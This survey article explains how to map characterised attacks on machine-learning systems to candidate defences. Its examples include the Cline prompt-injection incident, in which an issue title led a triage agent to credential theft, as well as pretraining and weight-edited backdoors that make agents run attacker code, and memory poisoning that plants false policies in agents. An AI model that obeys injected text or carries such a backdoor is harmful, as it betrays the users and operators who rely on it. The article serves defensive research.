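# Roadmaps from characterised attacks on machine-learning systems to candidate defences

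## What an attack-to-defence roadmap is and why security teams want one

An attack-to-defence roadmap systematically links described attacks on machine-learning systems to defences that may counter them. A machine-learning system derives its behaviour from data rather than from rules written by a programmer. Attackers can exploit this by tampering with the data, the finished model, or the inputs the model receives in use. There is now a very large body of research on these attacks and defences, and a roadmap helps a security team find the part it needs for its own system.

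The makers of Cline, an AI coding assistant, had to make such a choice early in 2026. Rizwan (2026) recounts in *Post-mortem* that in December 2025 they had set up an AI agent, a language model that can act through software tools, to sort the problem reports ("issues") that users file on the code-hosting site GitHub. Anyone could file an issue, and the agent could run shell commands, so an outsider could write instructions in an issue's title and the agent might carry them out. The attacker could then plant files in a shared cache. A nightly release job that held the team's publishing credentials would later load those files, giving the attacker a route to the credentials.

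A security researcher, Adnan Khan, reported the flaw on 1 January 2026. The team did not act until Khan made it public on 9 February. The team then removed the agent within 30 minutes and began to replace its credentials. But it deleted the wrong token for npm, the registry that distributes its command-line program. On 17 February someone used the surviving token to publish an altered version of the program that also installed OpenClaw, an unrelated AI agent, on users' machines. That version stayed up for about eight hours and was downloaded roughly 4,000 times, according to the count relayed in LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026).

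Suppose the team had turned to the research literature on 9 February. The agent's weakness is called prompt injection. In *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) had found 78 papers on it by October 2025, 37 on attacks and 41 on defences. They tested eight of the defences, and none combined high trustworthiness with high utility and low latency. Defences that control the agent's actions could enforce strict limits, but they often raised running costs to as much as three times the normal level, or refused so early that the agent became useless for complex tasks. Filters on the text that the model reads cost little to run, but more sophisticated attacks got past them. Prompt injection is also only a small part of the field. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards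 and Technology (NIST), reports more than 11,000 papers on attacks against machine learning between 2021 and July 2024.

Besides removing the agent, Cline's team stopped using the shared cache in any job that handles publishing credentials, gave up long-lived npm tokens, and began testing revoked credentials directly instead of trusting a dashboard. Most of these repairs break later steps of the attack, and a search for prompt-injection defences would not have turned them up. To find them, a defender has to know the whole path the attacker took.

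### Where attacks enter the pipeline

To build and use a machine-learning system, people collect data, train a model on it, distribute the model, deploy it and, increasingly, connect it to tools. An attacker can exploit each of these stages in a different way.

An attacker who can influence data collection can mount a data poisoning attack, inserting or altering training examples so that the model learns something the attacker wants. Making a classifier less accurate overall requires changing much of the data. *SoK* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2016) reports experiments on support vector machines, an older kind of classifier, in which the attacker had to flip about 40% of the training labels at random, or 30% when choosing examples that the model classified with confidence. Far less data is needed to plant a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains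 a trigger chosen by the attacker, so the model passes ordinary tests. ITPro's *The hidden cost of data poisoning in machine learning* describes a joint study by Anthropic, the AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute in which 250 documents were enough to plant one, regardless of model size.

The same method works on agents. Zhang (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, trained language models from scratch on partly poisoned text and then turned them into agents using clean data. With 0.1% of the pretraining text poisoned, the largest model (4 billion parameters) ran the attacker's command about 92% of the time when the trigger was present. The attack still worked occasionally at 0.0005%. The joint study gives its threshold as a number of documents and Zhang gives a share of the text, so the two results don't set a single limit for data filters.

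Some attackers tamper with training, and systems that keep learning from live data are especially exposed. *Advancing the Research and Development of Assured Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (Shipp, Clouse and colleagues, 2020) describes "boiling frog" attacks on anomaly detectors, in which the attacker makes the training data slightly more unusual at each update. No single change sets off an alarm, and the detector gradually learns to treat malicious activity as normal. In model poisoning, the attacker changes the model's parameters directly. Vassilev and colleagues find this mostly in supply chains and in federated learning, where many participants train a shared model and send their updates to a central server.

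Between training and deployment, a model is stored as a set of numbers called weights, and anyone who can write to that storage can change the model. Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026) describes Lazarus, a technique that implants a backdoor by altering fewer than ten rarely active neurons, without retraining. In one demonstration, a change of date alone made an agent download and run the attacker's code. Microsoft has not seen real attackers use Lazarus. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar danger for coding agents that developers build from other people's datasets and checkpoints (saved copies of a model).

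Once the model is in service, an attacker who can do no more than send it inputs still has several options. One is evasion: altering an input so that the model misjudges it, often with a change too small for a person to notice. A standard recipe, the fast gradient sign method, computes the altered input as

x* = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

where x is the original input, y its correct label, θ the model's parameters, J the error that training tries to reduce, and ε the size of the change. For an image, this moves each pixel by the same small amount in whichever direction raises the error. Papernot and colleagues report that a model with nearly the best accuracy of its day on handwritten digits got 89.4% of such images wrong. The formula requires knowledge of the parameters, but an attacker without it can train a substitute model, craft the images against that, and rely on many of them fooling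 the real one too.

Other attackers want information. In model extraction, they use the model's answers to work out its parameters or build a copy. Membership inference reveals whether a particular record, such as one patient's, was in the training data, and data extraction recovers pieces of that data. Attackers can also jailbreak generative models, using prompts worded to get past the developer's restrictions on harmful uses.

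Prompt injection is most serious when the model can use tools, because the harm depends on what the agent has permission to do. Wang and colleagues trace the problem to the fact that the developer's instructions, the user's request and whatever the agent has fetched from outside all reach the model in one sequence, and nothing reliably enforces which parts the model may treat as instructions. In a jailbreak the attacker is the user, whereas in indirect prompt injection a third party attacks the user or the operator by leaving text where the agent will read it, as happened to Cline's makers.

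### What a roadmap links

If an agent runs a command nobody asked for, the cause could be injected text, edited weights or poisoned pretraining data. The operator sees much the same thing in each case, but the defences differ.

| Attack | Compare weights with the original | Screen the pretraining data | Run the agent's code in a sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions injected into text the agent reads | No link: the weights are intact | No link | Limits the harm |
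| Backdoor edited into stored weights | Strong link, given a trusted original | No link: the edit comes after training | Limits the harm |
| Backdoor from poisoned pretraining data | No link if the original already contains the backdoor | Weak link: a few hundred documents are easy to miss | Limits the harm |

Help Net Security explains that Microsoft recommends comparing weights because ordinary fine-tuning changes them broadly, while an implant like Lazarus makes large changes to a few weight vectors. This method requires a clean original, which may not exist in Zhang's attack because the backdoor enters during the base model's training. The sandbox, an isolated environment from which code cannot reach the rest of the system, works the same way wherever the command came from, but it does not remove the cause.

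A roadmap generalises this kind of table. Given a set A of characterised attacks and a set D of candidate defences, it is a set of pairs R ⊆ A × D. Each pair, or link, records why the defence is expected to work and under what conditions. One attack may link to several defences, and one defence to several attacks. An attack may have no links, and a good roadmap records that gap. The defences are only candidates. Vassilev and colleagues point out that the widely used learning algorithms lack the kind of security proofs that cryptographers can sometimes give, and that engineers adopt many mitigations because they appear to work in practice. A link is therefore a reason to try a defence, and the defender still has to test it in their own system.

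A roadmap differs from two related tools, taxonomies and playbooks. A taxonomy sorts attacks. The NIST taxonomy sorts them by type of system, stage of the life cycle, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. A team can use it to identify the kind of attack it faces, but the classification is not enough by itself to choose a response. The boundary is not sharp, since Vassilev and colleagues also discuss mitigations for each main class of attack and mean their work to inform later practice guides. A playbook sets out the order of actions and who carries them out. Cline's trouble with the npm token was a playbook failure that even a perfect roadmap would not have prevented. The team immediately chose the right measure, replacing the exposed credentials, but had no step to confirm that the old token had stopped working.

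### Before an attack and after one

Defenders can use a roadmap after an attack or ahead of one, and *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) illustrates the difference with spam. Early filters looked for words typical of spam, so spammers misspelled those words and padded their messages with harmless ones. In 2005 they began to put the text inside images. Filter designers responded with signatures of known spam images and software that reads text from pictures. Spammers then added random noise to the images, and the designers moved on to classifiers that used low-level visual features. This defence was reactive, in that designers devised countermeasures by studying attacks that spammers had devised by studying the filters, and such a defence cannot prevent an attack that nobody has seen before.

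In proactive defence, the designer works out which threats are relevant, simulates those attacks, adds countermeasures where they seem necessary, and repeats the exercise before the system goes into service. A designer using a roadmap this way starts from a threat model and follows the links from every attack it includes, so the roadmap needs to be broad, because a missing row can leave a whole attack route open. Someone using a roadmap reactively starts from one incident and has little time, and the main danger is following the links from the wrong attack. Cline had a chance to defend proactively, because Khan's report described the attack route 39 days before the team acted on it.

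### How the idea developed

Biggio and Roli date the study of attacks on machine learning to 2004, when researchers showed that a few well-chosen changes to an email could fool simple spam filters. By 2006, Barreno and colleagues had sorted attacks by whether they happen at training time or test time, and sketched possible countermeasures.

Papernot and colleagues wrote in their 2016 systematisation that their threat model "serves as a roadmap" for exploring attacks and defences. The model set out attackers' goals and capabilities across the entire data pipeline, whereas earlier efforts had treated the learning algorithm in isolation. It was a roadmap for readers of the literature more than for defenders with a problem to solve. For example, the paper's table of attacks on deployed models sorts them by the attacker's knowledge and aim but has no column for defences, a subject the researchers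 judged less developed.

Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, interviewed a developer and a security specialist at each of 28 organisations (in some, one person did both jobs). Nearly nine in ten organisations said they lacked the right tools to secure their machine-learning systems and wanted guidance. The paper gives the count as 25 of 28 in one place and 22 of 25 in another, where it leaves out three government bodies that had not answered the question satisfactorily. Only five of the 28 claimed a working knowledge of adversarial machine learning. The sample was small and leaned towards security-sensitive businesses, which if anything makes the result more striking. Siva Kumar and colleagues found that defenders lacked, among other things, a curated repository of attacks and playbooks for responding to them.

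In October 2020 Microsoft and MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, released the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, a catalogue of attack techniques for security analysts and the forerunner of MITRE ATLAS. That same year Shipp and colleagues, writing for a working group of the US defence and intelligence agencies, observed that the mapping from risks to defences had "not been sufficiently investigated". They also complained that research concentrated on the model alone and, within that, on evasion. But when Siva Kumar and colleagues asked organisations which attack would hurt them most, ten named poisoning and two named adversarial examples, the inputs used in evasion. Most defences that worked for images and spam had limited success in protecting computer networks, so a link between an attack and a defence established in one domain could mislead a defender in another.

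The mapping from attacks to defences is still incomplete. *The Devil is in the Context*, a November 2026 study of prompt injection, offers a checklist for people who build defences to state where each one intervenes, which categories of attack they tested it against and which they left out of scope. It offers another for application developers to go through their own threat model and mark the categories that no available defence is claimed to cover.

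## Describing an attack precisely enough to choose a defence

An incident report that records only "adversarial input" does not give a defender enough detail to choose a defence, because the label covers any input designed to mislead the system. A defender who searches the literature for that phrase will mostly find work on evasion, and may start retraining the model on altered examples. Retraining is reasonable if the attacker uploaded a subtly changed image, but it does nothing if the attacker put a false statement in a document and an AI agent saved it to its memory.

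A more useful description has eight fields: the attacker's goal, their knowledge of the system, their access to it, the pipeline stage and component where the attack enters, the attack's preconditions, how long its effect lasts, the traces it leaves, and the strength of the evidence about it. Each field is included because its value can affect the choice of defence.

### Where the fields come from

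The oldest of these distinctions come from *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006), which describes attacks along three axes. Its running example is an intrusion detection system that learns to tell hostile network traffic from normal traffic. The first axis, influence, separates causative attacks, which alter the training process, from exploratory attacks, which only probe the finished system. The second is the security violation. An integrity attack gets hostile traffic classified as normal, and an availability attack causes so many errors that the system becomes unusable. The third, specificity, ranges from targeted attacks, which must get one particular intrusion through, to indiscriminate attacks, for which any intrusion will do.

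Barreno and colleagues then paired these classes with defences, which makes their paper a very early roadmap, though they called this part speculative. Against causative attacks they proposed regularisation, which changes what the learner minimises:

f* = argmin_f [ Σᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ) + λJ(f) ]

The sum measures how badly a classifier f fits the training examples, J(f) is a penalty on complicated classifiers, and λ sets the weight of that penalty. Raising λ makes the result depend less on fitting the data exactly, which reduces the influence of poisoned examples but also of legitimate ones. They proposed hiding information about the system to defend against exploratory attacks.

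The paper suggests randomisation only for targeted attacks. An attacker who needs one particular intrusion accepted has to move the decision boundary (the border between what the classifier accepts and what it rejects) past that point, which is harder if the boundary's position is partly random. An attacker who will settle for any intrusion depends much less on where the boundary lies. The defences in the paper's table depend almost entirely on the attack's influence and specificity, and switching between integrity and availability changes only one entry.

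*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011) added privacy as a third security violation, in which attackers use the system's responses to infer confidential information. It also illustrated specificity with two attacks on SpamBayes, a spam filter that learns from the words in a user's mail. In the dictionary attack, the attacker sends messages containing a huge vocabulary, and once the filter has trained on them as spam, it starts blocking legitimate mail of all kinds. In the focused attack, the attacker includes only words likely to appear in one expected message, such as a customer's order to a competitor.

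In Vassilev and colleagues' NIST taxonomy (2025), the attacker's goal is to compromise availability, integrity or privacy, or, for generative models, "misuse enablement", which means getting around restrictions on what the model will produce. The attacker's capabilities are more specific than Barreno's axis of influence. For predictive systems, they include control over the training data, the model, the test inputs or the source code, and the ability to send queries or set the labels on training examples. For generative systems, they also include resource control, the ability to change documents or web pages that the model will read while in use. Knowledge ranges from white-box (the attacker knows everything about the system) through grey-box to black-box (little or nothing).

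Neither scheme sorts attacks by preconditions, persistence, traces or strength of evidence, although NIST discusses all four under particular attacks. A defender also needs this information to decide what to do.

### How each field changes the choice

Two attackers with the same access to a model may require different defences because their goals differ. For example, both may be able to send queries, one to attempt membership inference and the other to copy the model. Differential privacy, a way of training that limits how much the output can reveal about any single record, protects against membership inference. NIST points out that it gives no guarantee against copying, because it protects the data and not the model. To defend against copying, *Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025), a guide from the Japan AI Safety Institute, suggests returning only the predicted class,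 without a confidence score, and monitoring for suspicious patterns of queries.

An attack description should record the attacker's goal separately from the outcome. *A Taxonomy and Terminology of Adversarial Machine Learning* (Tabassi, Burns and colleagues, 2019), a NIST draft that the agency has since replaced, treats consequences as a separate dimension because they depend on the defences as well as the attack, and may not be what the attacker intended. A spammer who mounts the dictionary attack may want the user to switch the filter off. If the user keeps it on and loses mail, the attack has done damage without achieving the spammer's goal.

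What an attacker knows about a model determines whether slowing their queries is worthwhile. An attacker who cannot see inside a classifier has to learn about it by querying it, and recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries to evade one, according to NIST. *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies* (Marshall, Parikh and colleagues, 2019), a guide for Microsoft's engineers, recommends a minimum time between calls to slow such attacks. But an attacker who has the model's weights, perhaps because the developer published them, can work out how to alter an input on their own machine. The defender then needs a model that is harder to fool, for instance through adversarial training, which adds altered examples with their correct labels to the training data. This usually makes the model somewhat less accurate on ordinary inputs.

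An attacker's access can be subtle. Developers of malware classifiers often train on files that anyone may submit, with labels supplied by antivirus software. An attacker can then control the examples but not the labels, and can mount a "clean-label" attack, in which every label is correct. A defence that searches for mislabelled examples will therefore find nothing. NIST reports that two common methods of screening training data, spectral signatures and activation clustering, were also ineffective against clean-label backdoors in malware classifiers.

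With language models, the defender also needs to know whether the attacker is a user. Suspending the account makes sense after a jailbreak, but after an indirect prompt injection it may punish the victim. The same question arises for agents with memory. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) discusses an earlier attack that works through queries alone. Its inventors claimed that over 95% of attempts to plant a malicious memory succeeded, though largely under idealised conditions. A rule that distrusts outside documents but trusts whatever users type would not stop this attack.

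The choice of defence can depend on the attacker's entry point even within a single stage. The publisher of a very large training set may distribute a list of web addresses, and an attacker can buy some of the domains and replace their content. If the publisher also supplies cryptographic hashes of the original content, anyone downloading the data can detect the substitution. This check fails if the attacker poisoned a page before the publisher computed its hash, because the hash will match the poisoned page. The remaining defence is to filter the data itself, and NIST warns that finding poison in a large corpus may be very difficult.

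Some attacks have preconditions that a defender can easily remove. In the Zombie Agents attack, malicious web pages get an agent to save harmful instructions. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) criticises this earlier attack because it works only if the agent stores the same text hundreds of times. A memory system that discards duplicates would therefore defeat it, but this defence does not help against an attack that needs only one successful write.

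Persistence has four main values: one request, one session, across sessions, and dormant in the weights. If injected text exists only in an agent's current context, ending the session removes it. *MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark for poisoned memories, gives a simple formal account of why this fails when the agent has a memory. After session t, the state of the memory is

M_t = U(M_{t−1}, τ_t)

where τ_t is the record of what happened in the session and U is whatever procedure updates the memory. Before the next session, the agent retrieves

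c_{t+1} = ρ(M_t, x_{t+1})

where x_{t+1} is the new task and ρ is the retrieval method. A poisoned search result or file in session t becomes part of τ_t, so it can enter M_t and come back in c_{t+1} or later, without the attacker doing anything more.

*Hidden in Memory* (2026) reports attacks of this type that caused ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to store invented facts about the user. An assistant can use such a memory even after the malicious content that produced it is gone, so the defender has to find and delete the memory as well as the source document. Clearing the memory does not remove a backdoor in the model's weights. Some backdoors survive both fine-tuning and additional safety training, so the defender may have to replace the model.

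The traces an attack leaves determine which kinds of monitoring can detect it. Someone who tests many altered inputs on a live service leaves a record, and Marshall and colleagues suggest raising an alert when several classifiers disagree strongly about inputs from one user or a small group. They also warn that an attacker can sometimes do all the testing offline against a substitute model, so that no traffic is visible until the finished input arrives and watching for probing helps little. Identifying an attack from its traces is a harder problem, but a description should at least list which traces the attack would leave and which it would not.

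The strength of the evidence for an attack affects which version of it to prepare for. NIST describes a study of 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing-page detector had marked as uncertain. The study found 100 adversarial examples among them, which attackers had made by simple means such as cropping, masking and blurring images, not by mathematical optimisation. Randomised smoothing, one of the stronger defences in the research literature, classifies many noisy copies of an input and guarantees its answer against changes below a certain numerical size. Cropping an image can change enough pixels to far exceed that limit. A defender who had read only laboratory papers might choose smoothing, whereas one who had seen these samples might start by adding cropped and blurred pages to the training set. It therefore helps to record whether anyone has carried out the attack outside a laboratory,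 and on what kind of data.

### One label, two incidents

The two incidents called "adversarial input" look very different once the fields are filled in. In the first, an invented but typical case, a seller on an online marketplace slightly alters a photograph so that an image filter will not recognise a banned product. The seller prepares the alteration on a substitute model and uploads the altered photograph once.

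The second is based on an example in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026). A network administration document states that re-entering credentials at a web address is standard procedure for keeping a WiFi connection. The attacker controls that address. The document contains no command to the agent. The agent reads it during an ordinary task and saves the statement as network policy. In a later session, a user asks for help with the WiFi.

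| Field | Perturbed image | Poisoned document in an agent's memory |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Integrity: get a banned product past the filter | Integrity, as a means of stealing users' credentials |
| Knowledge | None of the filter's parameters; enough about the task to train a substitute | None of the model or the memory's contents; public documentation of the agent |
| Access | Can upload images | Can change a document the agent will read; cannot edit the memory or pose as the user |
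| Stage and component | In use; the classifier's input | In use; the agent's long-term memory, by way of a document |
| Preconditions | An alteration that fools the substitute also fools the real filter | The agent saves the statement, and a later task brings it back |
| Persistence | One request | Across sessions, until someone removes the entry |
| Traces | The uploaded image, with no earlier probing | A plausible memory entry, often with no record of its source |
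| Strength of evidence | Many laboratory demonstrations; some real attackers use cruder alterations | Benchmark tests on two agents, both running the same model |
| Candidate defences | Adversarial training; randomised smoothing; feature squeezing | Stricter rules on what the agent may save; a record of each entry's source; checks on entries before the agent uses them |

The two lists of defences have nothing in common. Feature squeezing, for example, simplifies an input and compares the model's predictions before and after, since a large disagreement suggests tampering. This makes sense for an image with a carefully calculated disturbance, but the sentence about WiFi has no disturbance to remove. The model reads it correctly, and the failure is that the agent later treats a stranger's statement as established policy. Likewise, a record of where memories came from is irrelevant to an image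 filter that has no memory. Having a person approve important actions could help in both cases, but a defender could decide on that without any description of the attack.

The preconditions in the second column also suggest where to intervene. Dash and colleagues tested six classes of memory poisoning on two agents, OpenClaw and HERMES. With plausible false facts like this one, the attacker's content reached OpenClaw's memory in 8.33% of attempts and HERMES's in 64.5%. Once there, it affected behaviour in a later session 5.93% of the time for OpenClaw and 42.12% for HERMES. The product of the two rates, about 0.5% for OpenClaw and 27% for HERMES, is the share of all attempts that succeeded from start to finish.

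Both agents ran on the same language model, so the difference comes from how their developers built them. HERMES has a more permissive policy on what to save, and it automatically loads its memory into every new session, whereas OpenClaw retrieves memories only when the agent calls a search tool. Saving memories under stricter rules and retrieving them more selectively are therefore both promising defences. The exact percentages may not carry over to other systems, because the tests used one model and partly simulated the delivery of the malicious content.

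### Matching a description to published categories

After describing an attack, a defender still has to look it up, and the published frameworks classify attacks differently. Kiribuchi and colleagues sort attacks into eleven types by technical method, and their tables match each type to identifiers in the NIST taxonomy and in ATLAS, MITRE's knowledge base of attack techniques. Four rows from those tables, with the identifiers as given in 2025, show how uneven the match is.

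| Type in the guide | NIST | ATLAS |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion | NISTAML.022 Evasion; NISTAML.025 Black-box Evasion | Evade ML Model (AML.T0015); Craft Adversarial Data (AML.T0043); one other, on eroding a model's integrity |
| Prompt injection | NISTAML.015 Indirect Prompt Injection; NISTAML.018 Prompt Injection; four others, such as NISTAML.035 Prompt Extraction | LLM Prompt Injection (AML.T0051); RAG Poisoning (AML.T0070); two others, for jailbreaks and for extracting the system prompt |
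| Code injection (harmful code distributed with a model) | None | AML.T0011.000 Unsafe ML Artifacts; AML.T0018.001 Inject Payload |
| Adversarial fine-tuning (further training that removes safeguards) | None | None |

Kiribuchi and colleagues criticise NIST for giving one attack several identifiers. Model poisoning has three, depending on the type of system and the attacker's objective, and "Indirect Prompt Injection" and "Misaligned Outputs" describe the same attack from two points of view. They instead classify attacks by method alone and keep a separate list of eleven impacts, such as model leakage and system compromise. This is easier to use, and it suits defences that block a method whatever its purpose. But whether a defence works can depend on the attacker's goal, as it does with differential privacy, so a roadmap that adopts the simpler categories needs a separate field for the goal.

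A framework may mention an attack even if the corresponding cell in the table is empty. Kiribuchi and colleagues list adversarial fine-tuning as missing from the NIST report, but the report does mention "fine-tuning circumvention", in which someone with control of a model trains away its tendency to refuse harmful requests.

The WiFi document is harder to classify. None of the guide's eleven types is specific to agent memory. The closest type is prompt injection, and the closest ATLAS technique under that heading is RAG poisoning, which concerns the document collections that some systems search before answering. A defender who followed the label "prompt injection" would naturally try a prompt-injection detector.

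### How much detail is enough

That detector would probably perform poorly. Dash and colleagues tested four prompt-injection defences against two groups of memory-poisoning attacks. Attacks in the first group have a recognisable pattern in the text, such as an explicit command to remember something. Those in the second, which includes the WiFi document, look like legitimate content. The best defence, PromptArmor, detected 84.44% of the first group but only 42.5% of the second, and adapting it to memory poisoning did not improve the second figure. Retraining another detector, PIGuard, raised its detection of the second group from 18.34% to only 46.66%. The category "prompt injection" is too coarse here because it includes both attacks that a text classifier can recognise and attacks that it mostly cannot.

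"Memory poisoning" may also be too coarse a description. *MemPoison* (2026) divides it into three levels. At the first, the stored entry is visibly harmful. At the second, the harm appears only when the agent retrieves several entries together. At the third, a trigger activates the harm. Defences that screen entries before they are stored mainly dealt with the first level, and defences that examine what the agent retrieves helped with some attacks at the second. No family of defences covered all three. Linking "memory poisoning" to "screen new entries" would therefore be correct for some attacks and wrong for others, and a defender couldn't tell which from the description alone.

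The opposite mistake is to describe an attack so narrowly that the description fits only the original incident. If the row for the WiFi attack specifies the exact sentence and web address, the obvious defence is to block that address, and the attacker can register another. Similarly, several backdoor defences try to reconstruct the trigger by assuming that it sits at a fixed location in the poisoned examples, as it did in early attacks. Later attackers varied the trigger's location or made the trigger depend on the input, and NIST expects this to cause difficulties for these defences. Dash and colleagues recommend checking memories against what the agent has permission to store and do, instead of against a catalogue of known attack patterns, so that the check can also catch unlisted attacks.

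Describing attacks in more detail also leaves less evidence about each class. Barreno's three axes, with two values each, give eight classes of attack. Eight fields with just three values each would give 3⁸, or 6,561 combinations. Researchers have tested defences against only a small fraction of these, so a roadmap with a separate row for each would be mostly empty.

It is sensible to stop adding detail when more would not change the list of candidate defences. For the WiFi attack, it matters that the text contained no command, because this rules out relying on a detector, but not whether the text was about WiFi or expense claims. The exact wording and the address still belong in the incident record because they help the team search for other copies of the document. Early in an incident, several fields will be unknown. It is better to write "unknown" than to guess, and to keep the defences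 for each plausible value until the evidence rules that value out.

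## Working out what the attack was from the evidence it leaves

Defenders usually see an attack's effect first, such as a single misclassified image or a log entry for a command that nobody requested, and have to work backwards to the method. How far they get depends largely on what evidence they kept.

### Reading an attacked image

In July 2020 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the US military's research agency, called for proposals for a programme named Reverse Engineering of Deceptions. According to Route Fifty's *Reverse-engineering deception-based attacks* (2020), the agency wanted to automatically identify the tools behind deepfakes and adversarial attacks, so that defenders could target an adversary's particular weaknesses and develop responses at scale. DARPA's web page for the programme, *RED*, gives the aim as recovering an attack's "toolchain", the tools and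 processes that produced it. DARPA also wanted databases of toolchains, and hoped the information would help identify the people responsible.

In an early experiment, reported in *Attribution of Gradient Based Adversarial Attacks for Reverse Engineering of Deceptions* (2021), Goebel, Bunk and colleagues attacked two image classifiers, ResNet50 and VGG16, with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) and projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD repeats FGSM-like steps, each small, while keeping the total change within a limit. They then trained another network to sort images into 13 classes, one for untouched images and 12 for combinations of attack, settings and attacked classifier. The best version separated untouched, FGSM and PGD images with a mean average precision of 0.978, where 1 is perfect. On all 13 classes, the best score was 0.928.

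Recovering the settings was harder. Goebel and colleagues estimated a setting as a weighted average,

P_est = Σᵢ Pᵢyᵢ / Σᵢ yᵢ

where Pᵢ is the setting that belongs to class i and yᵢ is the network's score for that class. An average of this kind can never fall outside the range of settings used in training. Even inside that range it could be poor. The PGD attacks took 8, 12 or 16 steps, and the best estimates had a root-mean-square error of 3.42 steps. If the three values were equally common, someone who always answered 12 would have an error of only 3.27. The estimates of step size did beat a constant guess.

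The most informative part of an attacked image is the perturbation, δ = x′ − x, where x is the original image and x′ the attacked one. A defender normally has only x′, so Gong, Yao and colleagues (2022), in *Reverse Engineering of Imperceptible Adversarial Image Perturbations*, trained a denoising network D to recover the original, which gives the estimate x′ − D(x′). When they trained D only to match the original's pixels, a classifier gave the cleaned image the same label as the original 42.8% of the time. Agreement rose to 85.71% when they also required the classifier to classify the cleaned image as it did the original, and the estimated perturbation, added back to the original, to mislead the classifier as the real one did.

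The method needs many pairs of clean and attacked images for training, and access to the attacked classifier or a substitute. It worked well on AutoAttack, which was not in its training data, with 94.58% agreement. Agreement fell to 36.29% when the attacker knew the denoiser and designed the perturbation to survive it.

JPEG compression gives a much simpler estimate of the perturbation, because it tends to remove small perturbations. In *Reverse engineering adversarial attacks with fingerprints from adversarial examples*, Nicholson and Emanuele (2023) compressed each attacked image, subtracted the result from the attacked image, and called the difference a fingerprint. They trained networks to sort fingerprints into 17 classes: four attacks at four strengths each, and one patch attack, which puts a conspicuous pattern on part of the image. Accuracy was 84.49% with heavy compression (JPEG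 quality 25) and 85.05% with lighter compression (quality 75). When they added four more strengths of one attack, all close to each other, accuracy with the lighter compression fell to 72.11%. They used only successful attacks on an undefended classifier, and did not test attackers who tried to disguise their fingerprints.

Yao, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Can Adversarial Examples Be Parsed to Reveal Victim Model Information?*, tried to identify the model the attacker had used to compute the perturbation. They attacked 135 image classifiers in seven ways. The classifiers differed in architecture, filter size, activation function (the formula each neuron applies to its input) and the share of weights set to zero. The table compares some of their results, all for one architecture, with those of the fingerprint experiment. The CW attack searches for a very small perturbation, and the Square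 attack changes the image by random search.

| Input to the identifying network | Attack and strength: Nicholson and Emanuele | Model details from FGSM: Yao and colleagues | Model details from CW | Model details from Square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked image | 54.84% | 78.80% | 35.42% | 38.92% |
| Estimated perturbation | 85.05% | 94.15% | 64.46% | 44.14% |
| True perturbation | 99.4% | 96.89% | 96.66% | 44.37% |
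| Random guessing | About 6% | About 33% | About 33% | About 33% |

Most of the loss comes from having to estimate the perturbation. Square is an exception because its random search makes little use of the model's internal details, so even the true perturbation contains few clues about them.

### Attacks that are not on the list

A classifier trained on K known attacks divides all its confidence among them:

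p(1 | x′) + p(2 | x′) + … + p(K | x′) = 1

It therefore has to label an unfamiliar attack as one of the attacks it knows, sometimes with high confidence. This is a serious limitation in practice, since none of these experiments included crude alterations like the cropping and blurring in NIST's phishing example. Nicholson and Emanuele left unknown attacks to future work and suggested training methods that let a network detect inputs that belong to none of its classes.

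Gong and colleagues proposed comparing a new attack with a library of known ones and inferring its properties from the closest match. Yao and colleagues' results suggest when this might work. A network trained on one attack did reasonably well on others from the same family, such as those that limit the largest change to any pixel, but poorly on attacks from other families. Training on four attacks together helped with every attack except Square.

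Telling FGSM from PGD rarely changes the choice of defence, since adversarial training is a candidate against both. It is more useful to know whether the attacker queried the live system or worked offline on a substitute model, because limiting queries helps only in the first case. Yao and colleagues could often identify the source model when attackers prepared images on one model to use against another. But the attacks that transferred most easily between models, which an attacker with a substitute model would prefer, were also the hardest to trace.

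### Tracing a failure to poisoned data

Since 2023 several groups have worked backwards from a failure to the training data or text responsible for it. They build on Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022), in *Poison Forensics*, who started from one misclassified input x_a and its wrong label y_a and searched for the training examples that caused the error. Poisoned examples take effect as a group, so removing them one at a time shows little, and a large dataset has far too many possible groups to test. The method therefore eliminates innocent data in stages:

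1. For each training example, compute a gradient that approximates how the model's last layer would change if the model forgot that example.
2. Use these gradients to divide the examples into two clusters.
3. Make the model F approximately "unlearn" one cluster through a short round of extra training, which produces a model F⁻, and do the same for the other cluster.
4. Discard a cluster as innocent if ℓ(F(x_a), y_a) ≥ ℓ(F⁻(x_a), y_a), then repeat the process on the remaining data until nothing more can go.

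The loss ℓ is low when the model confidently gives the attacker's label, so the inequality in step 4 means the attack works at least as well without the cluster.

Shan and colleagues tested the method on nine combinations of attack and dataset, covering images and malware. At least 98.4% of the examples it flagged were poisoned (precision), and it found at least 96.8% of the poisoned examples (recall). A search took about two minutes for 762 face photographs and three and a half hours for 2.6 million. An older technique, influence functions, achieved less than 69% on a small image dataset and had not finished on a large one after 15 days.

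The first round of the search also helps distinguish poisoning from evasion. Evasion attacks and ordinary errors depend on fine details of the model, and unlearning either large cluster disturbs those details. If neither cluster passes the test in step 4, the cause is probably not poisoning. Shan and colleagues tried this on 2,000 evasion attempts and 500 ordinary errors, and the method classified none of them as poisoning.

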